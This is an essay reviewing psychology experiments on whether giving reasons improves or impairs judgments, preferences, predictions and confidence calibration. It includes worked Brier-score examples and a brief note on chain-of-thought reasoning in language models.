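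**Easy and plausible reasons.** Students in the poster study gave nearly three reasons for each poster. By an assistant's count, about 20% concerned colours, 54% other parts of the content and 22% a feeling or memory that the poster had prompted. Students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92). The difference was smaller for the paintings (1.59 against 1.20). Since the control group strongly preferred the paintings, Wilson and colleagues infer that the reasons did not reflect what had caused the students' first reactions.

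That seems likely, though it depends on comparison with the control group. Nobody measured how the students who wrote reasons had felt beforehand, since an early rating might have committed them to it. The number of reasons may also matter. In *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!* (Leisti, Vaahteranoksa and colleagues, 2022), people chose the better of two phone photographs and said why, and most choices seemed to rest on a single attribute. If people normally like a poster for one quality, asking them to fill half a page about it will bring in others that would not have affected their judgment.

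People who explain why they like something may adopt the attitude that their reasons imply. The assistant also estimated, from the written reasons alone, how much each student liked each poster. These estimates correlated 0.93 with the student's own ratings a few minutes later, and 0.58 with the choice of poster. The 0.93 correlation is weak evidence of a change in attitude by itself, because it would be the same if students had given honest reasons for an unchanged attitude. But students were randomly assigned to write reasons, and those who did rated the posters differently from those who didn't, so writing reasons must have changed some attitudes.

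Newell and Shanks, who note a similarly high correlation in the jam study, suggest that students matched their ratings to their reasons because they thought someone might check them for consistency. This is hard to believe, because the students had seen their reasons thrown away, and in the poster study nobody watched them choose. They may still have wanted to feel consistent, but then they would have been adopting the attitude that their reasons implied, as Wilson supposes. The objection about memory also doesn't apply to the poster study, since the posters stayed in the room while the students wrote.

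Explaining an attitude often doesn't change it. Benjamin Franklin joked that a reasonable creature can find a reason for anything she has a mind to do, and Wilson and colleagues agree that people often just justify what they already feel. Attitudes shift only if the reasons that come to mind conflict with the feeling. People can explain fairly well why they like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons and most of them are true. Even a false reason does no harm if it agrees with the feeling. Someone who loves a painting for its mood, but wrongly credits its colours, will still love it.

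To conclude that the new attitude is worse, Wilson and colleagues have to assume that the original preference was fairly good. That is reasonable for posters, because the test is whether the buyer stays satisfied. It is much less safe for a forecast. If a forecaster feels that the president will survive mainly because she has watched him survive before, reasons that lead her away from that feeling might well improve her estimate. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about feelings that people would be better off without, such as racial prejudice or a terror of public speaking.

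Just before choosing, students who had written reasons rated the poster they went on to take slightly higher than controls rated theirs. They were less satisfied than controls only when called weeks later, which fits the idea that the reasons had faded by then and their old attitude had returned. However, the caller didn't ask them to rate all five posters again, so we don't know whether they had gone back to preferring the paintings.

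The breakdown by poster raises another doubt. If the regret came from taking the wrong kind of poster, students who wrote reasons but still took a painting should have been as happy as the controls who took one. The six with humorous posters were the least satisfied (−0.45), but the fourteen with paintings averaged −0.10, compared with +0.23 for controls with paintings. That gap accounts for more than half of the overall difference between the groups. Writing reasons may have led some of these students to choose the Van Gogh when they would have been happier with the Monet. The gap could also be due to chance, or writing reasons may have reduced people's attachment to their poster without leading them to choose the wrong one. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into such small groups, but the same caution applies to their observation that the people with humorous posters regretted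 their choice most.

There is also some evidence that preferences people reach by reflecting can last. The literature review *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* describes a study by Hauser and colleagues in which people wrote an email to a friend setting out their rules for which products they would consider buying. A week later, they made decisions about a new set of 30 products. The rules predicted these decisions better if people had reflected before writing the email, either by making 30 realistic decisions or by working through a structured exercise on each feature. Like the people choosing homes, they had a list of features to consider, and the study tested whether they could state their preferences, not whether they were happy with their choices. Still, it suggests that practice at choosing makes the reasons people give afterwards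 more reliable.

### People who know the subject

Wilson's account implies that analysing reasons should be less likely to change people's attitudes towards subjects they know well. Someone who has thought about a subject for years will tend to have consistent beliefs about it, so whichever ones come to mind will support the attitude she already holds. In 1989, Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found that analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of people who knew a lot.

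The poster study looked for the same pattern by splitting students according to how many art courses they had taken.

| | Controls | Students who wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Few art courses: rating of paintings | 7.39 | 5.56 |
| Few art courses: rating of humorous posters | 3.63 | 6.08 |
| More art courses: rating of paintings | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| More art courses: rating of humorous posters | 4.17 | 4.97 |

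Writing reasons reversed the preference for paintings among students with little training in art but changed it little among those with more training. It also lowered later satisfaction, from 0.21 to −0.54 in the less trained group but only from 0.14 to −0.02 in the more trained group.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Only 35 students answered the question about art courses, and the standard test of whether training altered the effect was not significant for either the ratings (p = 0.10) or satisfaction (p = 0.14). A test designed around the predicted pattern was significant for satisfaction. Training made no detectable difference to which posters people took. Together with the study of politics, these results make it fairly likely that knowledge weakens the effect, but they don't show that knowledge removes it.

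A stable attitude can also be inaccurate. If an experienced political analyst fits each new fact to the same theory, she may have a dozen reasons to expect the president to stay in power and none to expect otherwise. Writing them down would not change her forecast, even if the theory is wrong.

Wilson and colleagues also wondered whether longer reflection would avoid the problem, since their participants wrote for only a short time. They could cite only one relevant result, in which people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once. People who instead concentrated on how they felt, without trying to explain it, did not show the same disruption.

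### Predicting one's own behaviour

A prediction of what someone will do can be checked, unlike a rating of a jam or poster, which has no correct answer. *Knowing What You'll Do* (Wilson and Lafleur, 1995) reports three studies in which college students predicted whether they would act in various friendly or unfriendly ways towards an acquaintance. Some first analysed why they would or would not do each thing. The researchers then compared the predictions with what the students did.

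Students who had analysed their reasons were more likely to say they would do the things they were asked about, and their predictions were less accurate. Writing about their reasons had changed what they expected to do but not what they did. This is some of the best evidence for Wilson's chain, because it shows a stated attitude changing while whatever governs behaviour stays the same. It also avoids the dispute over expert taste.

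The instruction asked students why they would *or would not* act, yet on average it shifted their predictions towards "yes". Wilson and Lafleur call this a confirmation bias. Perhaps it is easier to think of reasons for doing a specific thing than for not doing it. The effects were strongest when the behaviour clashed with how the student felt about the person, such as a friendly act towards someone she disliked. A student asked whether she will invite him for coffee might write that they share a class and that it would be polite. Both reasons may be true, but she still may not invite him.

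The students also became more overconfident, because their accuracy fell while their confidence stayed the same. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if students were 80% sure on average and 75% of their predictions came true, they would be overconfident by 5 percentage points. If analysing reasons cut their accuracy to 65%, they would be overconfident by 15 points. Confidence was still a useful sign of accuracy in witnesses who had described the robber, but nobody could have told from the students' confidence that their predictions had become worse.

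## Why the kind of task matters

People can recognise a face or enjoy a jam without knowing how they do it, which suggests the hypothesis that the effect of explaining depends on how people reach a good answer. Explaining should help when they weigh features they can name, because it prompts them to consider more features and weigh them consistently. It should hurt when they recognise a pattern or remember similar cases, because they will fall back on whatever they can put into words. For example, writing out her reasons should help someone estimate the price of a used car from its age, mileage and condition, but it might not help her judge whether the seller is lying.

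In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) tested whether the effect of explicit reasoning depends on the kind of task. In their laboratory study, reasoning explicitly before deciding made people's judgments worse on a task the researchers classed as intuitive and better on one they classed as analytic. This fits the hypothesis, but two tasks differ in many ways, and any of those differences could have produced the result. The hypothesis also needs a way to classify tasks before the results are in, because otherwise anyone can call a task intuitive just because explaining made people worse at it.

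### Predicting basketball games

Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight games in the round of 16 of the American college championship, using the 1995 and 1996 tournaments. One group had to analyse each game and list three reasons for their prediction. The other had to go by gut feeling and avoid drawn-out analysis. According to *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a guide to prediction contests, those who listed reasons picked 65.2% of the winners and those who went by gut feeling picked 70.4%, a difference of about 0.4 games in eight.

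Both groups would have done better by always picking the bookmakers' favourite, which won 78.1% of the time. Halberstadt and Levine suggested that listing reasons brings specific facts to mind, so people give too little weight to how the teams have generally performed. They also suggested that experts may predict games using an automatic skill that thinking disrupts.

The explanation about specific facts fits the scores. If people went against the favourites more or less at random, the scores imply that they picked the underdog in about 14% of games when they went by gut feeling and about 23% when they listed reasons. The explanation also fits a separate study by Kiesler and colleagues, in which the people who scored highest on a 25-question test of basketball knowledge were the worst at picking winners. The reasons they gave showed that they often relied on what they knew about particular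 teams and neglected past performance.

If that is what happened, basketball doesn't fit the original hypothesis very well, because the most useful consideration, that the stronger team usually wins, is easy to put into words. The experts may have left it out because it seemed too obvious to count as a reason, or they may have listed it and then let two less useful reasons outweigh it.

The result is also less secure than its statistical significance suggests. Everyone predicted the same few games, so recruiting more people could not have shown whether the finding holds for other games. In a year with more upsets, picking underdogs would have reduced accuracy less. The comparison group was told to trust their gut feelings, so part of the gap could come from a benefit of doing that.

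### Judging analogies

Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, chose a task in which the feature that matters is hard to describe. Participants read pairs of short stories and rated how well they matched, from 1 to 5. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk offers him some of her own, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In a good analogy to this story, a country's neighbour attacks it with badly aimed missiles. The country offers to sell the neighbour advanced computers, and the neighbour promises not to attack again. A superficially similar story also has a bird, a weapon and feathers, but its plot is different. An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who later shoots her with a bolt that carries them.

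Before rating each pair, some participants spent three minutes writing reasons for the rating they were about to give. Others wrote out the first story from memory, and a third group did a crossword. The first experiment had 72 participants. The second had 128 and added a group who rated the stories straight away.

| | Good analogies | Superficially similar stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
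| Experiment 1: crossword | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 1: recalled the first story | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 1: wrote reasons | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Experiment 2: no delay | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Experiment 2: crossword | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Experiment 2: recalled the first story | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Experiment 2: wrote reasons | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

People who wrote reasons separated the good analogies from the superficial ones less clearly. In the first experiment, the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the second, they gave less weight to a shared plot than controls did, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.03, or about 0.06 two-sided). Sieck and colleagues pooled the two experiments and estimated a probability of about 97% that giving reasons makes people worse at telling the two kinds of analogy apart, though they acknowledge that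 the effect is small.

Giving reasons had a larger effect on how generous the ratings were, raising them by 0.85 standard deviations compared with controls in the first experiment and by 0.60 in the second. Participants who gave reasons thus had a lower response criterion, whereas describing a face made people more reluctant to declare a match. The difference probably comes from what people wrote. In the first experiment, participants listed an average of 45.7 similarities and 7.1 differences across the twelve pairs. Recalling the first story also raised the ratings somewhat, so rehearsing details may be enough to make two stories seem alike.

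Most of the similarities people listed were single events, such as one character attacking another. They compared whole plots only about once for every two pairs of stories, and usually vaguely ("the themes were the same"). When they claimed that two stories shared a plot, they were wrong 42% of the time in the first experiment and 33% in the second.

But anyone who has noticed the plot of Karla's story can state it in two sentences. The participants found other things easier to write about. This suggests that the hypothesis should be about what comes readily to mind when people explain themselves, not what language can express.

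### Adding up features or remembering cases

Invented quantities give researchers more control, because a formula determines the right answer. They also let researchers work out how people reach their estimates. People may use cue abstraction, which means weighing separate features and adding them up, as a teacher does when she gives an essay points for its argument and points for its style. Or they may use exemplar memory, which means judging by similarity to remembered cases, as she does when she compares the essay with others she has read.

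Hoffmann and colleagues designed their bug-toxicity task around this distinction. Each bug has legs, antennae, wings and spots, and each of these features takes a value from 0 (absent) to 5. In the first of their two experiments, the formula was

toxicity = (4a + 3b + 2c + d + 2abc + bcd) / 8.5,

where a, b, c and d are the four features in an order that varied between participants. A bug with the values 5, 5, 4 and 0 has a toxicity of (20 + 15 + 8 + 0 + 200 + 0) / 8.5, or about 29. A bug with the values 5, 5, 0 and 1 looks fairly similar, but its toxicity is only (20 + 15 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 8.5, or about 4.

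Psychologists call such a task configural because the effect of one feature depends on the others. If a and b are both 5 and d is 0, raising c from 0 to 4 adds about 24 to the toxicity. If a is 0 instead, the same change adds less than 1. In the second experiment, the formula was simply 4a + 3b + 2c + d, which makes the task additive, or "elemental". The same two bugs score 43 and 36 under this formula, and raising c from 0 to 4 always adds 8.

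Cue abstraction suits the additive task but can only approximate the configural one. Exemplar memory can handle both, provided that similar bugs tend to have similar toxicity. Suppose someone remembers only the two bugs above, with their toxicities of 29 and 4, and now sees a bug with the values 5, 5, 3 and 0. It differs from the first by one point in total and from the second by four. In the model that Hoffmann and colleagues used, the weight of a memory shrinks exponentially with this distance. If each point of distance cuts the weight by about 40%, the two memories get weights of 0.61 and 0.14, and the estimate is

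(0.61 × 29 + 0.14 × 4) / (0.61 + 0.14) ≈ 24.

The true value is about 22. The person has come close without knowing anything about the formula, and she would have trouble explaining how.

People can list a bug's features more easily than they can describe its resemblance to bugs they saw earlier. Having to justify estimates might therefore push them towards cue abstraction, which should make them more accurate on additive tasks and less accurate on configural ones.

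### Having to justify an estimate

The first direct test, reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), supported half of this prediction. In the experiments, students predicted how popular various phones would be with elderly customers, and learned the correct answer after each prediction. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. Some students expected an interview at the end, in which they would have to justify their method and be scored on how well they did so (process accountability). The others expected to be scored only on accuracy (outcome accountability).

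On the additive version, process accountability led to better predictions than outcome accountability in a study of 87 students, with average errors of 2.46 and 2.73 on a ten-point scale. The advantage appeared only among students who did poorly on a test of abstract reasoning, perhaps because the others looked for rules without encouragement. On the configural version, students did equally well under both kinds of accountability, in this study and in an earlier one with 131 students.

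The 131 students in the study had barely learned the configural task, so they had little skill for the prospect of an interview to disrupt. The result therefore doesn't show that justification leaves memory-based judgment unharmed. The students' average error on the task was 2.35. By a rough calculation, someone who ignored the phones and gave the average popularity every time would have had an error between 2.3 and 2.6.

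In the doctoral dissertation *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga repeated the additive version with new students and added a version in which some features were irrelevant. Process accountability again did better, but its advantage was about half as large and the evidence was much less conclusive.

None of these comparisons included a group that was not accountable at all. The advantage of process accountability could therefore mean that expecting to justify a method makes people more accurate, or that expecting to be scored on accuracy makes them less accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues did include an unaccountable group. They tested 144 people on the configural task and 110 on the additive one. After training, everyone estimated the toxicity of 15 new bugs without having to justify anything.

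| | Had justified some estimates | Had split some estimates by feature | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural task: average error on new bugs | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Configural task: best described by cue abstraction | 49% | 36% | 44% |
| Additive task: average error on new bugs | 6.2 | – | 5.8 |
| Additive task: best described by cue abstraction | 78% | – | 87% |

The kind of task clearly influenced how people judged, since cue abstraction best described the judgments of twice as many people in the control group on the additive task as on the configural one. Having to justify their estimates did not reliably change people's strategy or accuracy on either task.

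Hoffmann and colleagues express the strength of this evidence in Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. For errors on the configural task it was 0.182 during training and 0.180 on the new bugs, so the data were about 5.5 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. By convention, a ratio between 3 and 10 counts as moderate evidence. Someone who had thought a difference 50% likely should now think it about 15% likely, and someone who had thought it 80% likely should still think it about 42% likely. The Bayes factor also depends on how large the researchers assume any effect would be. They used a standard default, and results that count against a medium-sized effect may be only weak evidence against a small one.

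The averages don't rule out a small harm from justification. A rough 95% interval for its effect on the configural task, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from 0.3 points better than controls to 1.7 points worse. On the additive task, the interval runs from 0.3 points better to 1.1 points worse.

A large benefit on the additive task looks unlikely. The data on the new bugs were 11 times as likely if justification did not help as if it did (Bayes factor 0.091). The top of the rough interval is a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations, whereas process accountability beat outcome accountability by about 0.6 in the study of 87 students. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may have made people worse in the earlier work, which would explain the discrepancy. The weaker pressure in their own experiments might also explain it, since participants wrote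 occasional notes for a stranger and didn't face an interview. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite work by Ashton from the early 1990s in which stating reasons improved accuracy on additive tasks even without social pressure.

There is some evidence of harm in other tasks that require something besides adding up features. Hoffmann and colleagues describe an experiment by DeCaro and colleagues in which filming people made them worse at learning categories that no simple rule could capture, but not categories that followed a rule. Sluga cites work by Eskenazi in which process accountability made people worse at finding a word that links three others, a puzzle whose answer often comes to mind suddenly. Both results fit the hypothesis, although being filmed is not the same as having to explain a judgment.

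Raters judged that only 70% of the written justifications on the configural task, and 56% on the additive one, gave any reason; the rest merely described the bug. Even people whose estimates best fitted exemplar memory mentioned an earlier bug in only about 8% of the justifications that gave reasons, compared with 6% for people whose estimates best fitted cue abstraction. If the classification is right, many people judged the bugs by remembering earlier ones but explained their estimates by the bugs' features. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this mismatch, but it didn't noticeably harm the estimates.

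Feedback may explain this, because participants learned the correct value after each of their 250 training estimates, so anyone who began to trust a bad reason soon found out. The students who tasted jam never learned whether their reasons had misled them, and the basketball experts got no such feedback before making their picks.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Explaining has a better record in problem solving. Sieck and colleagues cite a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith in which people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when they had to give a reason for each move. Gagné and Smith suggested that this requirement made people think harder.

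Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Performance hardly changed when people only voiced their thoughts as they occurred (the average correlation was −0.03), whether or not the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better on average than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

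A person doing a sum in her head who says "seven, carry one" is only voicing a thought she was having anyway. To explain why she carries the one, she has to think of something she didn't need for the sum. This extra thought can expose a mistake or introduce an irrelevant consideration. The average gain depends on which tasks researchers have chosen to study, so it doesn't contradict the harm found with faces and jams. Similarly, a forecaster could probably record her thoughts as they occur without much effect on her forecast, but having to defend the forecast might change it.

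Explaining doesn't always do harm on visual tasks. Leisti and Häkkinen (2017), in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, had students choose repeatedly between versions of a photograph that differed in blur, graininess, colour or brightness. Explaining their choices did not help while the task was completely new, but it helped them learn and made their preferences more consistent in the long run. The differences between the photographs were subtle but easy to name, unlike most differences between faces. However, the study measured consistency, which doesn't show whether the students' judgments were accurate.

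The same researchers discuss a proposal by Dijkstra and colleagues that the effect depends on the person as well as the task:

| | Can state what matters | Cannot state what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Has practical experience | Expert: explaining has no effect | Explaining hurts |
| Lacks practical experience | Explaining helps | Novice: explaining has no effect |

A newly qualified doctor who has learned a lot from textbooks but seen few patients should benefit from explaining her diagnoses. Giving reasons should worsen the judgments of an art lover who has seen many paintings but never studied them. This fits the poster experiment, where writing reasons mainly affected students with little training in art. The basketball results fit the scheme less well, because self-described experts became less accurate when they gave reasons. Deciding after seeing the results that they weren't real experts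 would make the theory hard to refute.

Some language models have shown a similar pattern. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on six kinds of task that people tend to do worse when they think in words. Models that reasoned first did clearly worse on three of them: judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar, recognising faces, and learning categories that have exceptions to an obvious rule. Results on the other three were mixed. The largest drop, 36.3 percentage points, was between two different models, GPT-4o answering directly and o1-preview reasoning first, so reasoning may not account for all of it. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, also found that models were worse at inferring patterns from examples when they reasoned step by step. This is weak evidence that some tasks are badly suited to step-by-step verbal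 reasoning, whoever does them. But current models are much stronger than these, and a model may fail at a task for different reasons than a person does.

### Where forecasts of world events fall

The evidence supports only a weaker form of the hypothesis. Its prediction about configural tasks has little support, because having to justify estimates did not reliably make them less accurate in any of the experiments with phones or bugs. Configural patterns can also be easy to put into words, as in "Long wings are dangerous only on a bug with long legs."

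The evidence better fits a narrower claim. Explaining seems to harm judgment when the reasons people find easiest to state are worse guides than the ones they would otherwise have used, and no feedback corrects them. This fits the results for the analogies, the basketball games and probably the jams. But it is an interpretation of existing results, and testing it requires an experiment that varies how useful the easily stated reasons are and keeps the rest of the task the same.

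Forecasting whether a president will fall is closer to picking basketball winners than to recognising a face, but some pieces of evidence will affect how much others matter. Suppose 2% of presidents fall in a quiet year, 4% when there are only mass protests, 4% when only the army is split, and 30% when both happen. A forecaster who adds up the separate effects will say 6% when the true figure is 30%. Having to give reasons needn't push her into this mistake, since she can easily write that protests are dangerous mainly when the army is split.

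The lack of feedback is a bigger worry. She may wait a year to learn whether one forecast was right, and in the meantime a plausible but useless reason could influence many of her other forecasts. Like the basketball experts, she will also know many specific facts, and being asked for reasons may make her think of these before the general record. If she writes three vivid paragraphs about this president's rivals, her forecast could end up far above the rate in her comparison class. She can guard against this by writing down that rate first, which the basketball experts were not told to do.

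## Reasons for, reasons against, and overconfidence

The basketball experts had to give three reasons for each prediction, but nobody asked them why the other team might win. Experiments comparing requests for supporting reasons with requests for opposing reasons have found that the type of request affects how sure people are of an answer more than which answer they choose.

### Reasons about general knowledge

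In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, participants chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. Before answering the next ten, they listed reasons for and against each answer in a four-box grid and rated each reason's strength from one to seven.

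| | Ordinary instructions | After filling in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (stated probability minus correct answers) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score, 0 to 2 scale | 0.492 | 0.418 |

Someone who said 50% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.5, so under ordinary instructions people's stated probabilities were almost worthless, even though they answered 63% of the questions correctly. The grid significantly improved both the Brier score and overconfidence. Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, but 4.0 of those points came from people getting more questions right, and that increase could have been due to chance.

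In a second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, Koriat and colleagues tested which reasons mattered. Everyone answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For 30 more, they chose an answer, wrote down their reasons, and then stated a probability. One group wrote their best reason for the answer they had chosen, another wrote their best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

| Reasons requested | Average stated probability | Overconfidence | Calibration error |
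|---|---|---|---|
| One in favour (66 people) | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against (55 people) | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each (68 people) | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Calibration error, the average squared gap between the probabilities people stated and how often they were right, fell significantly only in the group that wrote a reason against their answer. Koriat and colleagues conclude that people already think of supporting reasons when judging their confidence, so asking for one adds nothing, but that they tend to neglect contradicting reasons unless asked.

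This famous experiment found only a small effect. Writing a reason against their answer lowered people's average stated probability by less than one percentage point, and the fall in their overconfidence was not statistically significant. The experiment also doesn't show that asking for one reason for and one against works worse than asking only for a reason against. Calibration error fell by 0.006 in both groups, although the estimate was less precise for the group that wrote both reasons.

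Other evidence also suggests that asking for reasons both for and against is less effective. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people wrote both, the reason against often only qualified the reason in favour. Someone might write "I remember the Sabines from a painting of Roman soldiers" and then "but I may be misremembering the painting", which gives no reason to think that the Sabines were Indian. The researchers also tested 44 more people who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve either. The grid may have worked better because people had to list every reason they could find.

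Even people who had filled in the grid based their confidence mostly on the reasons supporting their answer. The strength of their first reason for the chosen answer correlated 0.66 with the probability they stated. For reasons that favoured the rejected answer or counted against the chosen one, the correlations were about zero. This is partly to be expected, since people seldom choose an answer when they can see a strong reason against it. But Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for counterarguments makes people less confident in general, while they still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. If so, writing counterarguments lowers confidence across all answers more than it makes people weigh the evidence for each one.

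Extra effort doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because writing a supporting reason also takes effort and had no effect. In a preregistered experiment with 1,706 participants, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020, *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*) likewise found that telling people to think slowly about statistical reasoning problems helped only slightly, if at all.

### When a discount on confidence helps

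Suppose a forecaster says 90% about whichever side she favours, but is right only 70% of the time. Her expected Brier score is

0.7 × (0.1² + 0.1²) + 0.3 × (0.9² + 0.9²) = 0.014 + 0.486 = 0.50,

which is no better than saying 50% every time. If thinking of counterarguments brings her down to 70%, her expected score becomes

0.7 × (0.3² + 0.3²) + 0.3 × (0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.126 + 0.294 = 0.42.

She still favours the same side every time. The change greatly helps someone who has to decide how much insurance to buy, but not someone who only wants to know which side she favours.

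Now suppose that she says 90% and is right 90% of the time. The same counterarguments and the same reduction make her forecasts worse.

| | Says 90% | Says 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The reduction hurts the second forecaster exactly as much as it helps the first. The break-even point is halfway between the two stated figures, so lowering confidence from 90% to 70% helps anyone who is right less than 80% of the time and hurts anyone who is right more often.

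Whether counterarguments help therefore depends on who is answering and how hard the questions are. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, summarises work by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who found that people are most overconfident when they do little better than chance. Overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises towards 80%, and above that people often become underconfident. Koriat and colleagues used questions that people got right about 64% of the time, so lowering people's confidence should help. On easy questions, the same grid might well have made calibration worse.

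### Explaining how something could happen

Koriat and colleagues let people choose which answer to defend, but other researchers have assigned people an outcome to explain. Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995) credits Ross and colleagues (1977) with first showing that explaining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and then explained why the patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they thought the patient more likely to do it. Researchers have since found the same effect with elections, sports matches and people's own success at solving anagrams. In one study, people who had explained a theory about social behaviour remained more confident in it a week later.

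The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can think of ways it could happen, and they have just thought of one. Koehler proposed a somewhat different account in a review of these experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it would account for the evidence. Meanwhile, they look for evidence that fits, read ambiguous evidence as fitting, and neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should raise their confidence in it, even if they don't write an explanation.

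Explaining an outcome makes people more confident, but writing a supporting reason did not, probably because the people writing reasons had already chosen an answer. Someone who has just answered "ancient Rome" already treats that answer as true, so one more reason for it changes little. But someone who has just read about a psychiatric patient has probably not thought about the Peace Corps until the experimenter mentions it. Koehler's account may also explain why students who analysed their reasons for doing or not doing something became more likely to predict that they would do it, since the question led them to imagine doing it.

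### Considering the opposite

If explaining one outcome makes it seem more likely, explaining the opposite outcome should make it seem less likely. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment by Anderson that tested people's beliefs about firefighters. He showed people invented data and asked some of them to explain why firefighters who liked taking risks were better at the job, or why they were worse. He then told them that the data were fictional. People who had written one explanation still believed in the relationship more strongly than people who had written none. Also explaining the opposite relationship greatly reduced this bias, though people still leaned towards the one they had explained first.

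Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared prompting people to consider the opposite with telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They ran two experiments, with 150 participants in all. One studied people's tendency to accept new evidence on a social issue more readily when it supports their own view. The other studied their tendency to test an impression of someone's personality by looking for confirmation. In both, the prompt to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than the instruction to be fair. People who are told to be fair may think they already are, whereas an instruction to consider the opposite gives them something specific to do.

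The alternative that people explain doesn't have to be the exact opposite. Hirt and Markman point out that most of these experiments had only two possible outcomes, which makes it impossible to tell why a second explanation helps. People might simply make a prediction midway between the two outcomes they have explained, or they might get confused and choose the middle of the scale. Or they might find a second outcome easy to explain and so think of further possibilities. To tell these apart, Hirt and Markman used events with more than two outcomes. Suppose a pupil moves from a special school to an ordinary one, and his marks could rise, fall or stay the same. If people choose a midpoint, those who explain a rise and then no change should make a more optimistic prediction than those who explain a fall and then no change. If they consider all three outcomes, both groups should predict about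 the same.

Hirt and Markman's results supported the last account. In the first two studies, a second explanation removed the bias even when it didn't concern the opposite outcome, and participants seemed to have considered alternatives they hadn't been asked to explain. The third study found that the alternative has to be plausible. For example, a forecaster who expects a president to stay in power is unlikely to become less sure after considering only a far-fetched way he could lose it.

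The number of alternatives can matter too. *When debiasing backfires* reports experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. People listed either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but those who had to list ten showed more of it, probably because they struggled and concluded that few other outcomes were possible. The grid didn't have this problem, since people could stop when they ran out of reasons, and they wrote only about three per question. Litchfield and Fan found another drawback when they asked people to explain thefts at a fast-food chain. Having several good explanations made some people feel they didn't need more data.

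Most of these studies measured whether people resisted a bias that the experimenters had created or expected, not whether their judgments were accurate. If explaining a patient's suicide raises someone's estimate of its likelihood from 10% to 20%, and a second explanation brings it back to 10%, the procedure has undone the experimenter's influence, but the original 10% may still have been inaccurate.

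More recent experiments have found modest effects. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which an estimate drifts towards a number that someone has mentioned, and found that experts' estimates drifted less if they first listed arguments against the number. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high anchor gave a 73.5% chance of using the same supplier again, compared with 68.2% for those who also considered the opposite. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, and significant only on a one-sided test. Considering the opposite did not detectably change their ratings of the supplier's service.

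### Predicting real events

Forecasts of real events are a better test, because the outcome shows whether lower confidence was justified. In a 1985 study, Hoch examined students' predictions about events in their own lives, including their job prospects, which they overestimated. Hirt and Markman count it among the studies in which considering alternative outcomes reduced overconfidence.

A much larger study found no such benefit. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers to choose a case due to go to trial, state the minimum result they would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 cases. They had asked 212 of those 481 lawyers, chosen at random, to give reasons why they might fail before stating a probability. Both groups gave an average probability of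 64.3%, and the lawyers reached their goals in about 57% of cases.

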